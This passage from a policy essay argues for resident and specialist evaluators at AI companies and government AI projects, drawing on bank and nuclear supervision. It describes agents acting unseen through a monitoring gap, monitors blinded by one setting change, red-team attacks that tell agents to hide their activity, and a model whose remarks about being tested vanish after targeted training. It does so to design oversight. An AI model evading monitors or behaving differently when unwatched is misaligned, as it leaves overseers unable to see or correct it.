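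Wills proposes giving supervisors the power to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the release of a model, as quoted in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on his work. Supervisors would normally start by checking whether the company managed risk well, and would examine its models directly when something looked wrong. For example, they might try to repeat a surprising safety test.

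*Supervising Risk* (2026), by Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, argues along similar lines. Charnock and colleagues list it with Wills's paper among works that draw on industries with on-site reviews, but note that none of these works sets out what embedded assessments of AI should involve in practice. Werbach's newsletter, *The Road to Accountable AI*, has also run a series on lessons for AI regulation from the supervision of banks and securities markets.

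Banking is an awkward model because three of the largest bank failures in American history happened under supervision. Tarullo (2026) observes that almost everyone, including the agencies responsible, put much of the blame on the supervisors. People may also have trusted the banks more because supervisors were watching them. An AI company could likewise gain unearned trust from having a team of evaluators, even if they saw little or the company ignored their warnings.

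Evaluators can reduce false reassurance by listing what they did not examine and how long each serious concern has remained open. A grade like those proposed by Brundage and colleagues would also show how much a clean report depends on trusting the company. But better reports don't ensure that anyone acts on them. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that banking regulation before 2008 suffered from a gap between discovering a risk and responding to it, and that AI governance now has the same gap.

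### How far the comparison with reactors holds

An AI company may change its models, monitoring and agents' permissions every week, while a reactor built decades ago changes slowly, so the case for continuous presence is stronger in AI. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each week that a change makes the latest assessment out of date. The table shows how often that assessment would still be right.

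| Time between assessments | Share of weeks in which the latest one still holds |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 86% |
| 13 weeks | 57% |
| 52 weeks | 19% |

If the weekly chance were only 0.2 per cent, which may be closer to the real rate for a reactor, an annual assessment would still be accurate in about 95 per cent of weeks. These rates are guesses, but even a rate well below 10 per cent would leave an annual audit of an AI company out of date for much of the year. Quarterly reports would also go out of date if evaluators looked only once a quarter, so the continuous work between reports matters more than how often they are published.

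The lack of settled standards has mixed effects. Nuclear engineers can estimate how likely a fault is to damage a reactor's core, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues for flexible supervision because nobody can yet write good detailed rules. This argument seems right, though incomplete, because an annual compliance auditor has little to check a company against except its own promises.

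An NRC inspector's finding begins with a requirement or standard that the nuclear plant failed to meet. Without such a standard, an AI company can dismiss an evaluator's concern as a difference of opinion, and the evaluator must rely on subjective judgement, which is the easiest kind to soften as a favour to the company. Evaluators would have more authority if they wrote down how they resolved each dispute and applied the same reasoning to the next case.

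Much of what AI agents do is visible only in logs, which weakens the case for stationing inspectors on site. UK bank supervisors tend not to station staff permanently in banks, while one of the main American agencies does. The same essay predicts that AI will be more like banking than nuclear power in this respect, with evaluators mostly working remotely and visiting for the most sensitive tests.

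Evaluators can read transcripts from anywhere, but it is hard for them to know what the logs leave out. OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts investigators received. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's software misclassify an agent's traffic, and monitors would then probably miss it. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who did not know the company's systems.

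A remote evaluator with 99.9 per cent of the logs might feel well informed and still miss the dangerous part. Evaluators need to understand how the company produces its logs to find such gaps, and the quickest way to learn this is usually to ask the engineers, which is easier on site.

A resident inspector's presence may also make staff more guarded. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees could censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see. Financial regulators require bankers to use work accounts for business messages, but two bankers can still talk privately in person. Annual auditors face the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because managers can prepare staff for scheduled interviews. Staff may relax around a resident inspector they see every day.

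The more serious danger is that engineers stop writing down their worries, leaving the company without its own record of them. Evaluators could treat internal messages as leads to check against other evidence and avoid quoting individuals in public reports. Engineers would then have less reason to fear that a candid remark will appear in the news, though this would not remove the problem.

Another difference is that AI evaluators have the skills that AI companies want to hire. Someone who has learned how models cheat in training is valuable to any developer, which makes it harder to keep a resident long enough to be useful. On the illustrative learning curve used earlier for nuclear residents, an evaluator who leaves after one year has, on average over the posting, about 37 per cent of the relevant knowledge. Good pay and interesting work would probably do more to keep evaluators than a rule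 against leaving.

Few companies train the most advanced AI models, so continuous oversight is easier to afford than the number of AI users suggests. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Teams of that size at five AI companies would need 75 to 100 people. If each person cost $500,000 a year, a team of 20 would cost $10 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's top threshold. A government could recover the money through fees, as bank and nuclear regulators do, so that companies would not choose their own evaluators or pay them directly.

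Finding 100 suitable people would be harder than paying them. They would come largely from the organisations that now test models before release, which would weaken that testing. Computing would also add to the cost, as the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed. Until there are more qualified evaluators, it may be better to put small resident teams at the few leading companies, with one shared group of specialists, than to spread evaluators thinly across every developer.

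### A constructed example: three months of training

The following example is invented, although its faults resemble real ones. A company trains a model for 13 weeks. From week 6, its engineers use checkpoints of the model as agents that write code and run experiments. Three things go wrong:

- In week 3, a mistake in the settings means that the model's rewards depend partly on what it writes in its private reasoning. Engineers find and correct the mistake after ten days.
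- At the start of week 7, a software update stops the monitors from seeing work that one agent delegates to another. Nobody notices.
- Between weeks 4 and 8, the share of tests in which the model remarks that it may be in a test rises from 2 to 20 per cent. Engineers add training examples to discourage such remarks, and by week 10 the share is back to 3 per cent.

Charnock and colleagues describe real cases behind each of these examples. Anthropic reported a reward error of the first kind that affected 8 per cent of training episodes. METR found unmonitored delegated work at Anthropic, which fixed the fault within a day. OpenAI's o3 model showed a similar rise in remarks about tests during training, though the later fall in the example is made up.

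A resident inspector starts the day with the overnight alerts, checking how many a person has reviewed and how long the others have been waiting. The inspector then reads a random sample of transcripts, including some that the monitors passed as harmless, and reviews the changes that engineers made to the training settings, the monitors and the agents' permissions. Later, the inspector attends a meeting about the training run, mainly to listen for anything that surprised the engineers.

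A resident inspector would probably hear about the reward error on the day the engineers found it. The inspector could then ask whether they plan to go back to a checkpoint from before the error or continue with a model that may have learned to write pleasing reasoning, which is most useful to ask while the engineers are still deciding.

The monitoring gap is harder to notice because it produces no alerts. With the illustrative 5 per cent daily chance of detection, a resident would have an 83 per cent chance of finding it in the 35 working days left in the run, but agents could act unseen for weeks before that. A weekly test would reveal the gap within about a week. The resident could send a harmless but suspicious-looking request along every route that agents use, including delegated work, and check whether the monitors flag it.

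A team of specialists visits in weeks 11 and 12. They test checkpoints from different weeks and find that remarks about tests become more common and then almost disappear. With only the latest checkpoint, they would see 3 per cent and might be reassured. The earlier checkpoints show when the fall happened, so the team can ask for the training data that engineers added just before it. They can then test whether the model still behaves differently when it has reason to think nobody is watching. The resident may have known about the added data but accepted it as a fix, and is unlikely to have the time or skill to run these tests alone.

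The specialists also attack the monitoring system by instructing an agent to hide what it is doing. METR did this sort of work at Anthropic in three weeks. If the resident had not already found the gap in the monitoring, the specialists would have a good chance of finding it.

The annual auditor may never see the training run in progress. A two-week audit at a random time of year has a 29 per cent chance of overlapping with 13 weeks of training. An auditor who arrives six months after the run ends can verify that the company carried out the tests it had promised in its framework before it deployed the model, that the right person approved the deployment, and that staff reviewed alerts on time. The auditor can also check whether the company reported the reward error and followed the specialists' recommendations.

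| Fault | Resident | Visiting specialists | Annual auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward error | Can question the repair as engineers plan it | Can test whether the error changed the model | Can check that the company recorded it |
| Gap in monitoring | Finds it within about a week, with routine tests | Likely to find it when they attack the monitors | May find it in records, months late |
| Vanishing remarks about tests | May accept the engineers' explanation | Best placed to test what lies behind the change | Likely to see only the final result |

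The auditor also checks the resident's work, which the table leaves out. If the resident's notes show that nobody tested delegated work for two months, the auditor can ask why. An auditor who never worked with the engineers will find that question easier to ask than the resident's colleagues would.

### Who could order a halt

Suppose the resident finds the monitoring gap and thinks the agents should stop until the company closes it. Under the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced, evaluators can only try to persuade the company. Under the plan by Charnock and colleagues, the resident would go to the designated senior employee, who could presumably stop the agents the same day. If that person refused, the matter would go to the board, which might take days to meet. An annual auditor would arrive far too late to affect the decision.

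A government supervisor with the powers Wills lists could intervene without the company's consent. But those powers concern the deployment of a model, and a company might argue that they don't cover training or its own use of an unfinished model. A law would have to cover both explicitly.

Giving an individual resident inspector the power to stop a training run would be unwise, because one person could be wrong and would face enormous pressure from the company each time they considered using it. A resident inspector at an AI company needs to be able to call an agency that can order a shutdown, as an NRC inspector can.

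Even an agency may act too slowly, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face went from reading files to running their own programs overnight. It would be safer for the company to agree in advance that agents stop automatically whenever the monitors fail a routine test, and restart only after someone outside the team approves. Engineers can save a checkpoint and resume from it later, so a mistaken pause wastes time and computing but loses little of the training. A serious incident can do more harm. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

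*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that governments can regulate how people use AI at home, but that structural features of the global race to build more capable systems weaken the usual methods of regulating training. This concern is reasonable for rules that hold back one country's companies while foreign rivals continue, but it applies less to inspection. Apollo Research notes that outsiders can examine a training run while it is under way, whereas tests of the finished model delay its release. Inspection would slow the company down only if it led to a halt, which should not be necessary in most weeks.

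Deciding who responds is urgent even without resident evaluators. At an event about the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. According to LawAI, he called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, a better view of internal deployment, and a government able to respond before the next major incident.

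### When the government runs the project

All these designs assume that the overseer and the developer are separate, but a government might train an advanced model itself in a classified facility. The state would then be developer, user and regulator at once, much as the Department of Energy was at the nuclear weapons sites before 1988. Commercial pressure would disappear, but officials who believed that a rival country was ahead could be as reluctant to pause as a company would be.

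Strict rules for government AI would help but would not be enough. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that no legislature can foresee every situation, and that a clever AI told to obey the law could still exploit its gaps. Someone therefore has to exercise judgement while the system is in use, and that person should not work for the project.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a partial model. It has long overseen sites full of military secrets, which suggests that secrecy alone is no reason to exclude outsiders. A similar board for AI could station evaluators with security clearances at the project and make formal recommendations that the responsible official would have to answer.

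A board that can't give orders depends on publicity, so the model fails if nobody outside can read its reports. The Board has been in this position since its weekly reports stopped in 2026. A secret AI project would have no public reports from the start, and outsiders might not know whether it had refused a request from its overseers.

Losing access to data would also hamper overseers more in an AI project than at a weapons site, where a resident inspector could still walk through the buildings. An AI evaluator whose login stops working can see little more than people at desks. The overseers should therefore keep their own copy of the project's logs on machines that the project's staff and AI agents can't alter.

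Some information could remain public without revealing secrets. The overseers could publish how many of their requests the project had refused, how many serious concerns had been open for more than 90 days, and whether an evaluator had been on site each week. If these figures stopped appearing, that would also be a warning. The Board's twice-yearly reports to Congress on denied requests are a precedent. The full classified reports could go to the relevant committees of Congress without passing through the project's managers.

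Publicity would still be weaker than at the weapons sites, so the overseers would need more formal power. For example, Congress could make the AI project's funding depend on the overseers regularly certifying that they had received the access they asked for. Officials would want an exception for emergencies, which Congress could allow if they reported each use within a day.

Who appoints the overseers also matters. The president nominates the Board's members and also heads the government whose work they examine, so he can weaken the Board by leaving seats empty. One remedy is to let members serve until a successor takes over. Another is to place the overseers under Congress, as GAO is. The Constitution would probably prevent an arm of Congress from ordering the executive branch to stop a project, but Congress could cut off the project's funding.

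The government might also buy a model from a company and adapt it in secret. Apollo Research has warned that without deeper access, governments may struggle to vet models they buy for high-stakes uses. Evaluators who joined after the purchase would have missed the original training run, so the contract should give them the company's checkpoints, training records and earlier evaluation reports, and the right to question the engineers who built the model.
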